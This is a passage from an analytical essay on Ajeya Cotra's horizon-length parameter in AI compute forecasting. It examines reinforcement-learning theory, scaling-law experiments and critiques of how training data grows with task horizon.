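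This is narrower than the definition in her report, which also counts noisy feedback and chance. If a model is given the right answer for only one photograph in a hundred, it takes about a hundred times as much data to tell whether a change to the model helped. H therefore rises about a hundredfold under the 2020 definition but stays the same under the 2021 explanation. The noise scale also rises about a hundredfold.

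Filan asked why the distinction mattered if the aim was only to estimate computation. Cotra answered that she was willing to assume future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but she expected their horizons to be longer. On this account, K already includes an ordinary amount of noise, and H covers only the wait for feedback. This gives H a clearer meaning, but the formula's estimate will be too low for any transformative task with much noisier feedback than the tasks used to fit K.

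### The effective horizon in reinforcement learning theory

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) define a quantity with almost the same name in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, to explain why reinforcement learning works well in some environments and fails completely in others. In the worst case, only one sequence of actions earns a reward, and an agent with A possible actions at each of T steps may have to try around half of the A^T sequences to find it.

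Most environments are much easier than this, and the authors designed a simple algorithm to measure how much easier. At each step, the algorithm tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. It then finishes the episode m times with random actions, averages the rewards, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. The total number of steps this takes is

T² × A^k × m = T² × A^H, where H = k + log_A(m).

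The effective horizon is roughly how far ahead an agent must search exhaustively before random play is enough to identify the best action. More precisely, it is the smallest H that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best strategy. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. Two standard algorithms solved that problem in fewer than 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula gives about 10^25 steps.

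Laidlaw and colleagues computed this quantity for 155 environments from Atari and other common benchmarks. For PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, predictions based on it had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of data training took, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier formula. These predictions were typically off by a factor of about 30. Predictions of whether PPO would find the best strategy within five million steps were correct 86% of the time. The measure was worse at predicting how much adding intermediate rewards would help, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for another algorithm, DQN.

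Researchers can compute this horizon independently, and it predicts data needs fairly well. Unlike Cotra's, it appears in the exponent, so in a game with ten possible actions, increasing the horizon from 10 to 11 multiplies the data needed by ten. In Cotra's formula, the same increase would add 10%.

The effective horizon also doesn't depend directly on how long rewards are delayed. If every good action earns an immediate reward, the effective horizon is short. Moving all those rewards to the end of the episode doesn't change it, because random play still reveals which early actions lead to a higher total. The effective horizon becomes long when success requires one exact sequence of actions that random play almost never finds. Episode length still matters through the T² in the formula, but a task with feedback only after a year could be easier to learn than a task that takes an hour.

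The measure also depends on where the agent starts. A repeat of the calculation for 82 environments, with a pretrained agent in place of random play, predicted how much the pretraining changed the data needed. In this sense, a task therefore has a separate effective horizon for each agent that might begin learning it, rather than a single one. This gives Shah his measure of difficulty, but it also supports Kokotajlo's point that earlier training can change how much training a task needs.

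The measure has two large gaps for Cotra's purpose. It ignores generalisation, the ability to apply what worked in one situation to similar ones, and it applies only to environments where the same action always has the same result. Computing it also requires a complete table of the states an environment can reach. This table had tens of millions of entries for some of these simple games, even when they were shortened to 200 steps or fewer.

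## Does the data needed for training grow in proportion to the horizon?

Cotra's formula makes the data a model needs proportional to H. Another reader of her draft, who like Filan thought H resembled the most useful batch size, asked why the relationship should be linear. The data might grow logarithmically, exponentially or in some other way, and the reader suggested spreading probability over several of these forms.

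Going from Cotra's central short horizon (32 seconds) to her central medium one (8.8 hours) multiplies the data needed by 1,000 if data grows in proportion to the horizon. The factor would be about 32 if data grew with the square root of the horizon, and about 3 if it grew with the logarithm of the horizon in seconds. If data doubled with every extra minute, the factor would be more than 10^158, and nobody could ever train on such a task.

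The reader added that progress in reinforcement learning might consist mostly of such changes. The reader thought people had rightly dismissed the standard algorithms of five years earlier as a route to general intelligence, because their data needs grew exponentially. The important improvements since then had reduced the base of the exponential or removed the exponential growth.

Cotra agreed that this uncertainty was a big deal. She thought it was implicitly leading her to give more weight to the short-horizon anchor and to the possibility that training would take more computation than any anchor implied. But she predicted that clean, artificial cases would show linear growth. For example, she expected the computation for training to double if a developer inserted a blank screen after every frame of an Atari game or StarCraft.

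Data grows linearly with the horizon only if the number of samples stays the same as each sample gets longer. She is probably right that this holds for the blank frames, where the model has to process twice as many frames but needs about as many games as before because there is nothing new to learn. But this is also the easiest case for her. A year-long project contains many more decisions than an hour-long one, and each additional decision makes it harder to tell which of them caused the result, so the number of samples needed may grow too.

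### Counting episodes

Theorists have studied this question for small problems, in which an algorithm can keep a table of every state and action. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) presents an algorithm that needs a number of episodes that grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. It also conjectures that the number would not depend on the horizon for the best possible algorithm. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) then proved that, if the number of states and actions is fixed, a constant number of episodes is enough to get within a fixed margin of the best strategy, whatever the horizon.

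Longer episodes contain more data, so longer horizons require more compute even if the number of episodes needed stays the same. If 1,000 episodes are enough at any length, making each episode ten times longer means processing ten times as many steps. Cotra's formula also makes data grow in proportion to the horizon, so it assumes a constant number of episodes.

But the support is limited. With a fixed number of states, a long task presents no more kinds of situation than a short one, which is rarely true of real work. The 2020 algorithm also simulates every strategy in the set it considers, so its computation grows with the number of strategies even when it needs few episodes. This extra computation could matter more to an estimate of training compute than the saving in data.

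### A task with an adjustable horizon

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to test the effect of the horizon on neural networks. At each step the model receives a random digit, labels it, and immediately gets a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The label does not affect which digits come later.

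The natural horizon of this task is one step. Hilton and colleagues lengthened it artificially by having the training algorithm credit each label with later rewards as well. They controlled this through the discount rate γ, the factor by which the algorithm shrinks a reward for each step of delay:

**γ = 1 − 2 / (h + 1)**

Here h is the explicit horizon, set to ten values from 1 to 256. When h is 1, γ is zero and each label is credited only with its own reward. When h is 256, γ is about 0.992, and a label is credited with more than half of a reward 80 steps later, although it had no effect on that reward.

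These later rewards act as noise. The algorithm can learn their average and subtract it, but it can't subtract the random variation around the average. Adding up that variation over all later steps gives

**γ² / (1 − γ²) × Var(r) = ¼ × (h + 1/h − 2) × Var(r)**

where Var(r) is the variance of a single reward. The extra noise is zero when h is 1, 3.5 times Var(r) when h is 16, and 63.5 times when h is 256. The variance of the gradient therefore has two parts: one that is inherent in the task, and one that comes from giving credit to the wrong actions and grows almost linearly with h. A developer can offset a given increase in variance by making the batches larger by the same factor. So the number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance should be

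**a + b × h**

where a and b depend on the model and on the level of performance.

The experiments largely agreed. Hilton and colleagues counted the steps that models of different sizes took to reach 99% accuracy, and the totals closely followed a straight line with an intercept as the horizon grew. The fit was worse for short horizons and large models. At the shortest horizons, lengthening the horizon reduced the data needed, which they suspected was due to poorly chosen training settings.

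They also examined how the horizon affects the relationship between model size and compute. This matters for Cotra's method because she extrapolates to models far larger than any in existence and treats H as a multiplier. If a longer horizon changed the exponent of the scaling law, the error in her estimate would grow with model size. In theory, once h is large, increasing it should multiply the compute for every model size by the same factor and leave the exponent unchanged. The measured exponent fell from 0.80 at a horizon of 1 to 0.66 at 256, but the larger models had not trained long enough at the long horizons to give a reliable measurement.

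The fitted curves also show that the horizon had a weak effect over this range. The table gives the compute budget at which a model of about a million parameters is the best size, relative to the budget at a horizon of 1.

| Explicit horizon h | Compute implied by the fitted curves | Compute if proportional to h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 16 |
| 64 | 2.4 | 64 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 128 |
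| 256 | 4.8 | 256 |

The formula a + b × h gives roughly this pattern if a is about 70 times b. The individual figures are rough. Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the exact values of their fitted constants, and the models compared do not all reach the same accuracy.

Differences between tasks were much larger. On a one-against-one version of Dota 2, a model had to train for about 2,000 times as long as a model of the same size on the digit task with a horizon of 1. The exponents for the two tasks were very similar. Earlier work on models that generate text or images found that small images needed only about 20 times as much training as text.

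A longer horizon could plausibly explain the gap between Dota and digits, but the two tasks differ in many other ways. Nobody measured Dota's effective horizon separately, and inferring it from the factor of 2,000 would make Cotra's formula true by definition.

### How much could a fixed cost save?

The term a is a requirement that stays the same whatever the horizon. Cotra's formula has no such term. To see how much difference it can make, suppose a is 1 million steps and b is 10.

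| Horizon h | Steps needed | Relative to h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,010 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,010,000 | 1.01 |
| 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 2 |
| 10,000,000 | 101,000,000 | 101 |

A horizon 1,000 times longer takes only 1% more data, because nearly all the data is needed to learn things unrelated to the delay. For a language model, these might be grammar and facts about the world. By the last row, however, the horizon accounts for almost all the data, so making it ten times longer again would take nearly ten times as much.

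Measuring the data needed at a horizon of 1 and multiplying by h overestimates the data needed at horizon h by at most a factor of (a + b) / b. In the invented example, this factor is about 100,000. With the ratio suggested by the digit task, it is about 70, which is less than two of the six orders of magnitude between Cotra's central short and long horizons. Very long horizons therefore need far less data than this estimate only if a, the fixed part, is enormous compared with b, and nobody knows the ratio for a real job. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fixed part is negligible for any realistic set of tasks.

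The digit task also leaves out most of what makes long tasks hard. Each step is independent, so a long horizon only adds noise, and the model never has to explore to find a good strategy or wait for a reward. In a real project, the algorithm has to look far ahead because early actions affect the result. Hilton and colleagues suggest that in richer tasks the horizon might change during training, as an agent masters the skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback. In that case, an average H measured early in training would be too low.

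When a commenter asked whether these results should raise or lower the long-horizon estimates, Hilton replied that it depended on what one had expected. Anyone who had assumed that data was proportional to the explicit horizon should lower their estimate, because part of the data requirement is fixed. But the experiment did not account for sparse rewards, and including them might raise it again. He added that the paper supported two assumptions behind the neural network anchors, namely that reinforcement learning follows scaling laws with exponents similar to those for other kinds of training, and that the multiplier on data can vary a lot between tasks. This might be a reason to give those anchors more weight, which could move the overall forecast in either direction.

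### When more data doesn't help

In some robotics tasks, a long horizon does more harm than Cotra's formula would suggest. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from recorded behaviour without trying anything itself. They chose four difficult simulated tasks. In three of them, a robot arm either rearranges eight cubes or solves a button puzzle called Lights Out, with 20 or 24 buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. For each task they generated up to a billion steps of data, a thousand times more than usual. To make learning easier, they gave the algorithms exact positions rather than camera images.

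None of the four standard methods could solve all the tasks, and on the cubes all four scored zero with every amount of data. Success rates often stopped rising well short of 100%. If that is a true plateau, no amount of extra data would be enough, and the question of linear growth doesn't apply. On easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, the same methods generally improved with more data. Park and colleagues also tried networks up to 35 times larger, longer training and seven other changes, but shortening the horizon generally worked better than any of these.

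They trace much of the problem to temporal-difference learning, in which an algorithm estimates how promising a situation is partly from its own estimate for the next one. An error in one estimate carries over to the estimate for the preceding situation, so errors build up over a long chain of steps.

To test this, they built a simple combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions. At each position the agent chooses between two actions, and the right one moves it forward while the other sends it back to the start. They compared an algorithm that bases each estimate on the next step with one that looks 64 steps ahead, so that errors pass through 1/64 as many links. As the lock got longer, the one-step version got worse faster, and its estimates were much less accurate. This is better evidence than the cubes, because adding cubes makes a task more complicated as well as longer, whereas here they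 ran both algorithms on the same lock.

Park and colleagues tried two ways to shorten the horizon in the robotics tasks, both separately and combined. The algorithm can base its estimates on results 25 or 50 steps ahead, or one network can choose intermediate goals for another to carry out.

| Task | Steps of data | Best standard method | Best method with a shorter horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 1 billion | 0% | 27% |
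| 20-button puzzle | 1 billion | 19% | 98% |
| 24-button puzzle | 1 billion | 16% | 72% |
| Humanoid maze | 100 million | 76% | 91% |

For a developer who can only use the standard methods, Cotra's formula would underestimate the data these tasks need. But the improved methods learned from the same data, so much of the difficulty came from the algorithm rather than the task. This supports her suggestion that researchers may find ways to shorten horizons, although no method mastered all four tasks even with shorter horizons. Park and colleagues point out that errors don't accumulate in this way when a model learns to predict the next token, so the result doesn't carry over directly to language models.

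### How quickly the evidence fades

A better algorithm can't recover information that the data doesn't contain. Emadi (2026) proves in *The Critical Horizon* that when feedback comes only from the final outcome, the evidence it gives about an early step can shrink exponentially with the number of steps between that step and the outcome.

The theorem concerns a process of H steps that ends in success or failure. Someone wants to know from the outcomes whether step t tends to go well or badly. Immediately after that step, the two possibilities differ by an amount Δ², a standard statistical measure of how easy they are to tell apart. Each later step blurs the difference and preserves at most a fraction η of it. A test whose two error rates add up to no more than ε then needs at least

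**n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H − t) × Δ²)**

outcomes. In one of Emadi's examples, η is 0.9 and Δ² is 0.1. A million outcomes are then enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. Doubling the number of outcomes extends this critical horizon by fewer than seven steps, and reaching back 1,000 steps would take more than 10^46 outcomes. Running many attempts from the same starting point helps only a little.

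The theorem requires η to be below 1 at every step. If each state leads to a distinct successor, η is 1 and no evidence is lost. The theorem also requires that the next state depend only on the current one, once the states have been simplified to something like "valid so far" or "contains an error".

The critical horizon therefore depends heavily on how much later events blur the effects of earlier ones. In a simple case, a process is either on track or off track and switches between them with probability p at each step, so η is (1 − 2p)². With the same million outcomes, the critical horizon is about 55 steps if p is 5% and about 2,900 steps if p is 0.1%. Nobody has good estimates of p for the kind of work a transformative model would do.

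The theorem is also less damaging than it appears, because a step with so little effect on the outcome usually doesn't matter much. In the example with η at 0.9, the success or failure of a step 110 steps before the end changes the chance of overall success by at most 0.05 percentage points, so a model that never learns to get this step right loses very little. If an early decision strongly affects the result, as the choice of research question often does, its effects persist through the later steps, and the outcome contains more evidence about it.

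The exception is when success is very rare. Suppose the model in the digit task labels 100 digits and gets a reward only if all of them are right. A model with 90% accuracy would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would learn almost nothing from most of them. A model with 99% accuracy would succeed 37% of the time. If the reward were instead the number of correct labels, the 90% model would get useful feedback from every attempt, and the amount of data it needs should grow roughly linearly with the length of the task, as in the experiment by Hilton and colleagues.

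The data needed to train a model on the same task can therefore grow linearly or exponentially with the horizon, depending on how the developer scores the task. The amount needed also depends on how good the model is when training starts.

Emadi proposes checking the work at intermediate points, because each check restarts the decay. The number of checks must rise nearly in proportion to the length of the process to avoid exponential growth in the data. This is practical for a mathematical proof if someone can verify the individual steps, but much less so for a research programme whose early choices nobody can judge until years later.

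### Why a longer task can be easier

The writer Gwern Branwen gives several reasons for doubting that there is even a meaningful correlation between how long-term a task is and how badly AI will do at it.

A longer task leaves more room to correct mistakes. A chess grandmaster may lose a very fast game that they would have won with more time. A chief executive who hires the wrong person can dismiss them and hire someone better, so an AI in that job wouldn't need to judge every candidate correctly. In Emadi's framework, such corrections are one reason evidence fades, because the outcome no longer depends much on the first attempt. A task can therefore provide very poor feedback about its early steps and still be fairly easy to do well.

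People write far more about some long tasks than about many short ones. There may be billions of words about the decisions of chief executives, including case studies, speeches and calls with investors. Descriptions of fetching coffee leave out the movements involved, because people don't know how their own bodies perform them. Gwern imagines an AI that runs a company well by email but can't bring a visitor a cup of coffee.

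Some tasks are also only superficially long. Gwern expects that playing 1,000 games of noughts and crosses and then being told the total score would not be much harder for an AI to learn from than playing one game at a time. When a long task is hard to learn, the cause may be exploration rather than delayed feedback, as in the worst case that Laidlaw and colleagues describe, where only one sequence of actions earns a reward. An agent given a recording of an expert might learn such a task without attempting it.

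Not all of these points are relevant to Cotra's formula. Extra time to correct mistakes makes a skilled agent more successful, but that doesn't mean the agent needed less data to become skilled. Written records and expert demonstrations are more relevant, because they could replace many long episodes of trial and error.

Gwern also looked for an environment in which researchers could lengthen the delay between actions and consequences without changing anything else, and found no obvious candidate. Ms. Pac-Man is really a series of short games. In chess and Go, longer games may simply mean stronger opponents. NetHack, a dungeon game, rewards long-term planning but also depends on obscure tricks that even human players rarely discover by themselves. The later experiments only partly solve this problem. Researchers can adjust the horizon freely in the digit task, but actions there have no delayed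 consequences. Actions in the combination lock do have delayed consequences, but a longer lock also gives the agent more answers to memorise.

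## Can anyone estimate the horizon length of a real job?

Even if data needs were exactly proportional to the horizon, a forecaster would still need to know the job's horizon. Pablo Villalobos, a staff researcher at Epoch AI, investigated whether anyone could estimate it and published a summary, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, in about 2023.

The hypothesis in the title is that the compute needed to learn a task depends on the size of the model, the horizon length of the task, and an exponent that is common to all tasks. In Cotra's notation, this amounts to

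**training compute ∝ H × P^(1 + α)**

The common exponent makes the hypothesis useful for forecasting. If α is the same everywhere, researchers can measure it on text, which is plentiful and easy to collect, and only H differs between text and a job such as running a company.

Villalobos thought researchers could estimate H either by fitting a scaling law to the task itself or by reasoning about how long its feedback loops are. He thought the experiments needed to fit a scaling law would be too difficult for almost everyone, and that reasoning from feedback loops would probably overestimate H.

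### Fitting a scaling law

To fit a scaling law, researchers train models of several sizes on the task and measure how much data each one needs. Villalobos thought only a few organisations could do this accurately, and only for training methods that already exist. His main evidence was that leading teams had made mistakes even with language, the task they knew best.

The mistake concerned how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, recommended very large models trained on relatively little data. Later that year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, extended the method to images, video and mathematics, and described the exponents as "nearly universal". Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal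 Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

The table shows what each result implies for a developer whose compute budget grows tenfold. The last column gives the corresponding α in the formula above.

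| Measurement | Growth in model size | Growth in data | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, language | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 0.37 |
| Henighan and colleagues, small images | 4.5 times | 2.2 times | 0.54 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, language | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 1 |

Cotra's brain-sized model has about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3. It would need 16 times as much data as GPT-3 if the exponent α is 0.37, and 1,700 times as much if α is 1. The error of using 0.37 instead of 1 therefore has the same effect as a hundredfold error in H. Cotra used 0.8, which avoided most of this error.

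Researchers have since found some of the causes. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to extrapolating from the early part of training runs. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced one of the original results by copying the old settings, including the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Whatever the compute budget, the schedule warmed up over 1.6 billion tokens and finished after 131 billion, so a run that stopped after 5 billion would have spent nearly a third of its length on the warm-up.

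The corrected result for language has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) rechecked the analysis and found no meaningful change in the recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. But it is harder to predict how much compute a given level of performance will take than to decide how to divide a compute budget. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the standard formula to four published sets of results and searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. When the curves were extended to 300 times the largest training run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same performance differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Better curve fitting would remove some of this difference, but not necessarily all. In an artificial example, estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed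 by a factor of 75. By comparison, the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is about 300 billion times the compute of AlphaStar, the largest training run of 2019.

Villalobos did not think the conflicting exponents refuted the hypothesis, because the measurements were noisy and the experiments on images had probably gone wrong in the same way as those on language. He still thought it more likely than not that data should grow in proportion to parameters. When a commenter took his argument to be that uncertainty about α alone made the forecast useless, he replied that H would be hard to estimate even if α were exactly 1.

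So the history of the exponent is indirect evidence about H. It shows that skilled researchers can get such experiments wrong even on a task with immediate feedback and almost unlimited data. The experiments would be harder to get right for a job with slow, expensive feedback.

Reinforcement learning experiments have become more careful since then. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied two games, the space shooter Starpilot and the dungeon game Craftax. To find good training settings for each game, they tried 1,372 combinations of 7 learning rates, 7 batch sizes, 4 model sizes and 7 compute budgets. The resulting scaling laws predicted performance fairly well at up to 100 times the compute used to fit them. The best model size grew as a power of compute, with exponents of 0.44 and 0.43 for the two games, near the 0.5 that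 Hilton and colleagues had suggested careful measurement might find in every domain.

The exponents are nearly the same, but by the fitted laws, a model that does the same computation per frame should train on several hundred times as many frames in Craftax as in Starpilot. The algorithm discounted future rewards at the same rate in both games, so the explicit horizon doesn't account for this difference, though the networks' different designs may explain part of it. Researchers can therefore measure something like H for a small game, but only by training on it. In Craftax, a smaller model also briefly overtook a larger one as the budget grew, apparently because the agent stopped fighting enemies once it learned to enter the dungeon. Zheng and colleagues concluded that there may be no single scaling law for all environments, which counts against the common exponent.

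### Reasoning about feedback loops

If no model can yet learn a job, a forecaster has to estimate its horizon length by reasoning about the job. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* compares balancing a pole on one's hand with running a company. Someone balancing a pole sees the effect of a movement in less than a second, while a company's decisions may take months or years to play out. The horizon of running a company could therefore be up to 100 million times as long. If so, a model of the same size would need up to 100 million times as much compute to learn it.

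Villalobos thinks this kind of reasoning probably gives too high a figure. People learning to run a company probably get much of the relevant feedback in far less time than months or years. For example, a manager can often tell within a minute that an explanation has confused someone. But nobody knows how to divide the job into skills with shorter horizons, or how much each skill matters.

The horizon length of the whole job is also misleading if a model learns most of its skills elsewhere, such as in pretraining, or trains on progressively harder examples.

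Villalobos concludes that forecasters can't use the hypothesis in practice to estimate the compute for transformative AI, because it is hard to measure horizon length accurately and to account for compute-saving techniques such as curriculum learning. He calls this a weak conclusion, and leaves open whether the hypothesis is true when a developer trains directly on the task. He finds the empirical evidence on this question inconclusive and the theoretical evidence weakly positive, and thinks the hypothesis might still offer useful qualitative insights.

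His proposal to give each phase of training its own horizon still requires the forecaster to guess how many long samples the model needs, and the total compute can depend almost entirely on that number. Suppose a brain-sized model first trains on Cotra's 650 trillion samples, each one second long, and then on samples that each last a year. About 20 million of the year-long samples would take as much compute as the whole first phase. Using only 20,000 of them would add 0.1% to the first phase's compute, while using 20 billion would multiply it by about a thousand. A forecaster who knows that the feedback takes a year still can't tell which of these numbers is closer.

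### When a job mixes short and long skills

Cotra recognised this problem in 2020. She described three views of how the horizons in a mixed task might combine, which give very different values of H.

On one view, the hardest part of training by far is learning to predict what comes next, which is a short-horizon task. Learning it gives the model concepts that it can use on many other tasks after a little fine-tuning. If this is right, the effective horizon length of any job is close to the length of a single prediction.

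On another view, long-horizon training dominates, because a substantial fraction of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, must exercise the long skills directly. If the long skill takes a year, 1% gives an H of at least 3.7 days, in Cotra's medium range, and 10% gives at least five weeks, in her long range. H would fall below 17 minutes only if fewer than one in 30,000 samples were year-long.

One guess at this fraction comes from the size of the genome. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network as compact as the genome, but found it more plausible that the genome's size indicates how much there is to learn over long horizons. With her scaling law, 750 million parameters need about 21 billion samples, or one in 30,000 of those a brain-sized model needs. If each of those 21 billion samples lasts five years, the average horizon is about an hour and a half. But the mouse genome is about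 the same size as the human one, so by the same reasoning, a model with a mouse-like ability to learn new games should have cost only two or three million dollars to train. Cotra took the absence of any such model in 2020 as substantial evidence against the idea.

The last view is exponential decay, in which each timescale, from the shortest up, takes a share q of the samples still left, and the longest takes the rest. With ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times the one before, the average is

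**H = q × [1 + 10(1 − q) + 10²(1 − q)² + … + 10⁸(1 − q)⁸] + 10⁹(1 − q)⁹**

When q is 0.8, 80% of the samples last one second, 16% last ten seconds, and 3.2% last 100 seconds. Each timescale has a fifth as many samples as the one before, but they are ten times as long, so it contributes twice as much to the average. The contributions are 0.8 seconds, 1.6 seconds, 3.2 seconds and so on up to 205 seconds, plus 512 seconds from the longest samples. They add up to an average of 921 seconds, or about 15 minutes.

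When q is 0.2, each timescale has 80% as many samples as the one before but contributes eight times as much to the total. The total is 138 million seconds, or 4.4 years, and the longest samples account for 97% of it.

| q | Effective horizon length | Cotra's range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | Long |
| 0.5 | 25 days | Long |
| 0.7 | 7.4 hours | Medium |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes | Short |
| 0.9 | 9 seconds | Short |

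To choose between Cotra's anchors by this method, a forecaster would have to know whether q is closer to 0.7 or 0.8, and nobody has measured q for any job. Even the 15-minute average would require a brain-sized model to go through about 330 million samples, each 32 subjective years long.

The result also depends on how finely one divides the timescales. With q still at 0.8, spacing them by a factor of about three instead of ten reduces H from 15 minutes to 2 seconds, while a factor of a thousand raises it to three months. A forecaster who used finer divisions should also choose a smaller q, since skills of similar length presumably have more in common. So q depends on the spacing as well as the job, and nobody can judge whether 0.8 is reasonable without knowing the spacing.

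All these calculations assume that training divides neatly into samples of separate skills. In Cotra's example of an agent that learns to move and then learns which way to go, H was about 2 steps with one long sample for every 10,000 short ones. If there were one long sample for every 100 short ones, H would be 100 steps. She noted that it is very hard to tell what fraction of a real agent's capacity goes to each skill, and that the question might not make sense. She began her investigation leaning towards the view that long horizons dominate, and ended it very uncertain.

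### The case of OpenAI Five

Cotra's real example of a mixed task was OpenAI Five, the Dota player, which she thought had won with a horizon of about two minutes in games of about twenty minutes. The published settings suggest a much longer horizon. According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), the average game lasts 40 minutes, and the training algorithm discounted rewards by a factor of 1 − 1/6300 per step. Sixteen steps take 2.1 seconds, so a horizon of 6,300 steps is about 14 minutes. A reward 40 minutes away then still counts for about 6% of its value. With a two-minute horizon, a reward 20 minutes away would count for less than 0.01%. Cotra may have had an earlier version of the player in mind, and a year later she gave Filan a figure of five to ten minutes. OpenAI Five still won with an explicit horizon much shorter than a game, but the final result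 counted for far more in its training than her figures imply.

The disagreement is about the explicit horizon, which the developers set themselves. The effective horizon length is harder to estimate. OpenAI Five's training algorithm sent corrections back through 2.1 seconds of play at a time, discounted rewards over 14 minutes, and trained on games that lasted 40 minutes. Someone reasoning about feedback loops could have defended any of these as the relevant timescale, though the longest is more than a thousand times the shortest. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists long time horizons among the game's difficulties and reports that OpenAI Five beat the world champions and won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. The training clearly worked, but that doesn't show which horizon determined how much compute it needed.

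### Is a broad distribution the right response?

Even if nobody can measure H, a forecaster can spread probability over all its plausible values, as Cotra did. Villalobos defends this approach because he thought refining her broad distribution with better estimates of the horizon would be too hard to be worth the effort. His criticism therefore applies mainly to people who pick one horizon for a job and trust the result.

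This seems right, but it makes the forecast much less informative. Suppose the compute that developers can afford, after allowing for better algorithms, grows tenfold every three years. Cotra's range for H spans nine orders of magnitude, so the date when a developer could afford the training would vary by 27 years across that range.

The middle of the forecast also depends on where the distribution starts and stops. Leaving aside her other anchors, Cotra put 31% of the weight on the short range, 46% on the medium and 23% on the long. Someone who knew only that H was between one second and 32 years, and considered every order of magnitude equally likely, would put a third on each. Cotra set the lower limit near the shortest horizons of existing tasks. She set the upper limit above the time our ancestors took to grow up and reproduce, so the evolutionary argument affects even the forecast of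 someone who claims to know almost nothing about H.

A forecaster who rejects that argument might cap the horizon at 1.7 weeks, the top of the medium range. With equal probability on every order of magnitude, that cap would reduce the median horizon from 8.8 hours to 17 minutes and the compute estimate by a factor of about 30, though neither median would be based on a measurement of a real job.

A broad distribution over H also accounts only for uncertainty about its value. If data needs grow exponentially with the horizon, or if learning a long task takes a large fixed amount of training and little more, the formula is wrong for every value of H in the range.

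Villalobos suggested perhaps leaning towards shorter horizons, because researchers had already turned many apparently long tasks into short learning problems. His examples were language-model pretraining and expert iteration, the method behind AlphaZero.

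## How could a language model learn long tasks by predicting the next word?

A language model might learn most of what a long task requires during pretraining, where it gets feedback on every token, and then need only a little practice on the task itself. Shah and Kokotajlo both made this argument while discussing Cotra's draft. Shah imagined a developer who pretrains a model much as OpenAI trained GPT-3, then fine-tunes it on a long, transformative task at negligible extra cost. The model could then do the long task, even though the average horizon over its whole training would still be short. Shah called this an important reason for the weight he put on short horizons. Kokotajlo thought people learn in largely the same way. He also pointed out that a model can get plenty of practice at tasks that take days and still have a short average horizon.

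### How many long episodes can a developer afford?

Suppose a model makes 10^13 predictions in pretraining, each worth 0.3 subjective seconds, for a total of 3 trillion. The table shows what happens when the developer adds longer episodes, assuming every subjective second takes the same amount of compute.

| Episodes added | Average horizon | Compute relative to pretraining alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 seconds | 1 |
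| 1 million of one hour | 0.3 seconds | 1.001 |
| 1 billion of one hour | 0.66 seconds | 2.2 |
| 1 million of one year | 3.5 seconds | 11.5 |
| 1 billion of one year | 53 minutes | 10,500 |

A million one-hour episodes barely change the average or the compute, but a billion episodes more than double both. Fewer than 100,000 year-long episodes are enough to double them. Cotra's formula assumes that the model needs as many long samples as short ones, which would mean 10^13 episodes. So for hour-long tasks, the argument works only if pretraining reduces the number of episodes needed by a factor of more than 10,000.

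Shah tried to estimate the reduction with a formula that Hernandez and colleagues had fitted in 2021 to models pretrained on text and fine-tuned on computer code:

**D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38**

N is the number of parameters, D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, and D_T is the amount of additional fine-tuning data that pretraining replaces. Shah assumed a brain-sized model that needs 10^13 samples, and a long task with a horizon 10 million times that of pretraining. Without pretraining, learning the long task would take 10 million times as much compute as learning a short one. Larger models benefit more from pretraining, so he looked for the model size that minimized total compute, which was about 1,160 times the original. At that size, the long task would take 600,000 times as much compute as the short one, a reduction of a little over one order of magnitude. The calculation barely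 changed his forecast. He called it "super bogus" because nobody knows whether the formula holds for such large models or such different tasks.

Even this saving seems to come from an error. Shah counted the extra compute for pretraining a larger model but not for fine-tuning it, although each long sample would take about 1,160 times as much compute. With the extra fine-tuning compute included, enlarging the model no longer saves compute, and pretraining a model of the original size saves only about 13%. Under this formula, the long-horizon stage would still use nearly all the compute.

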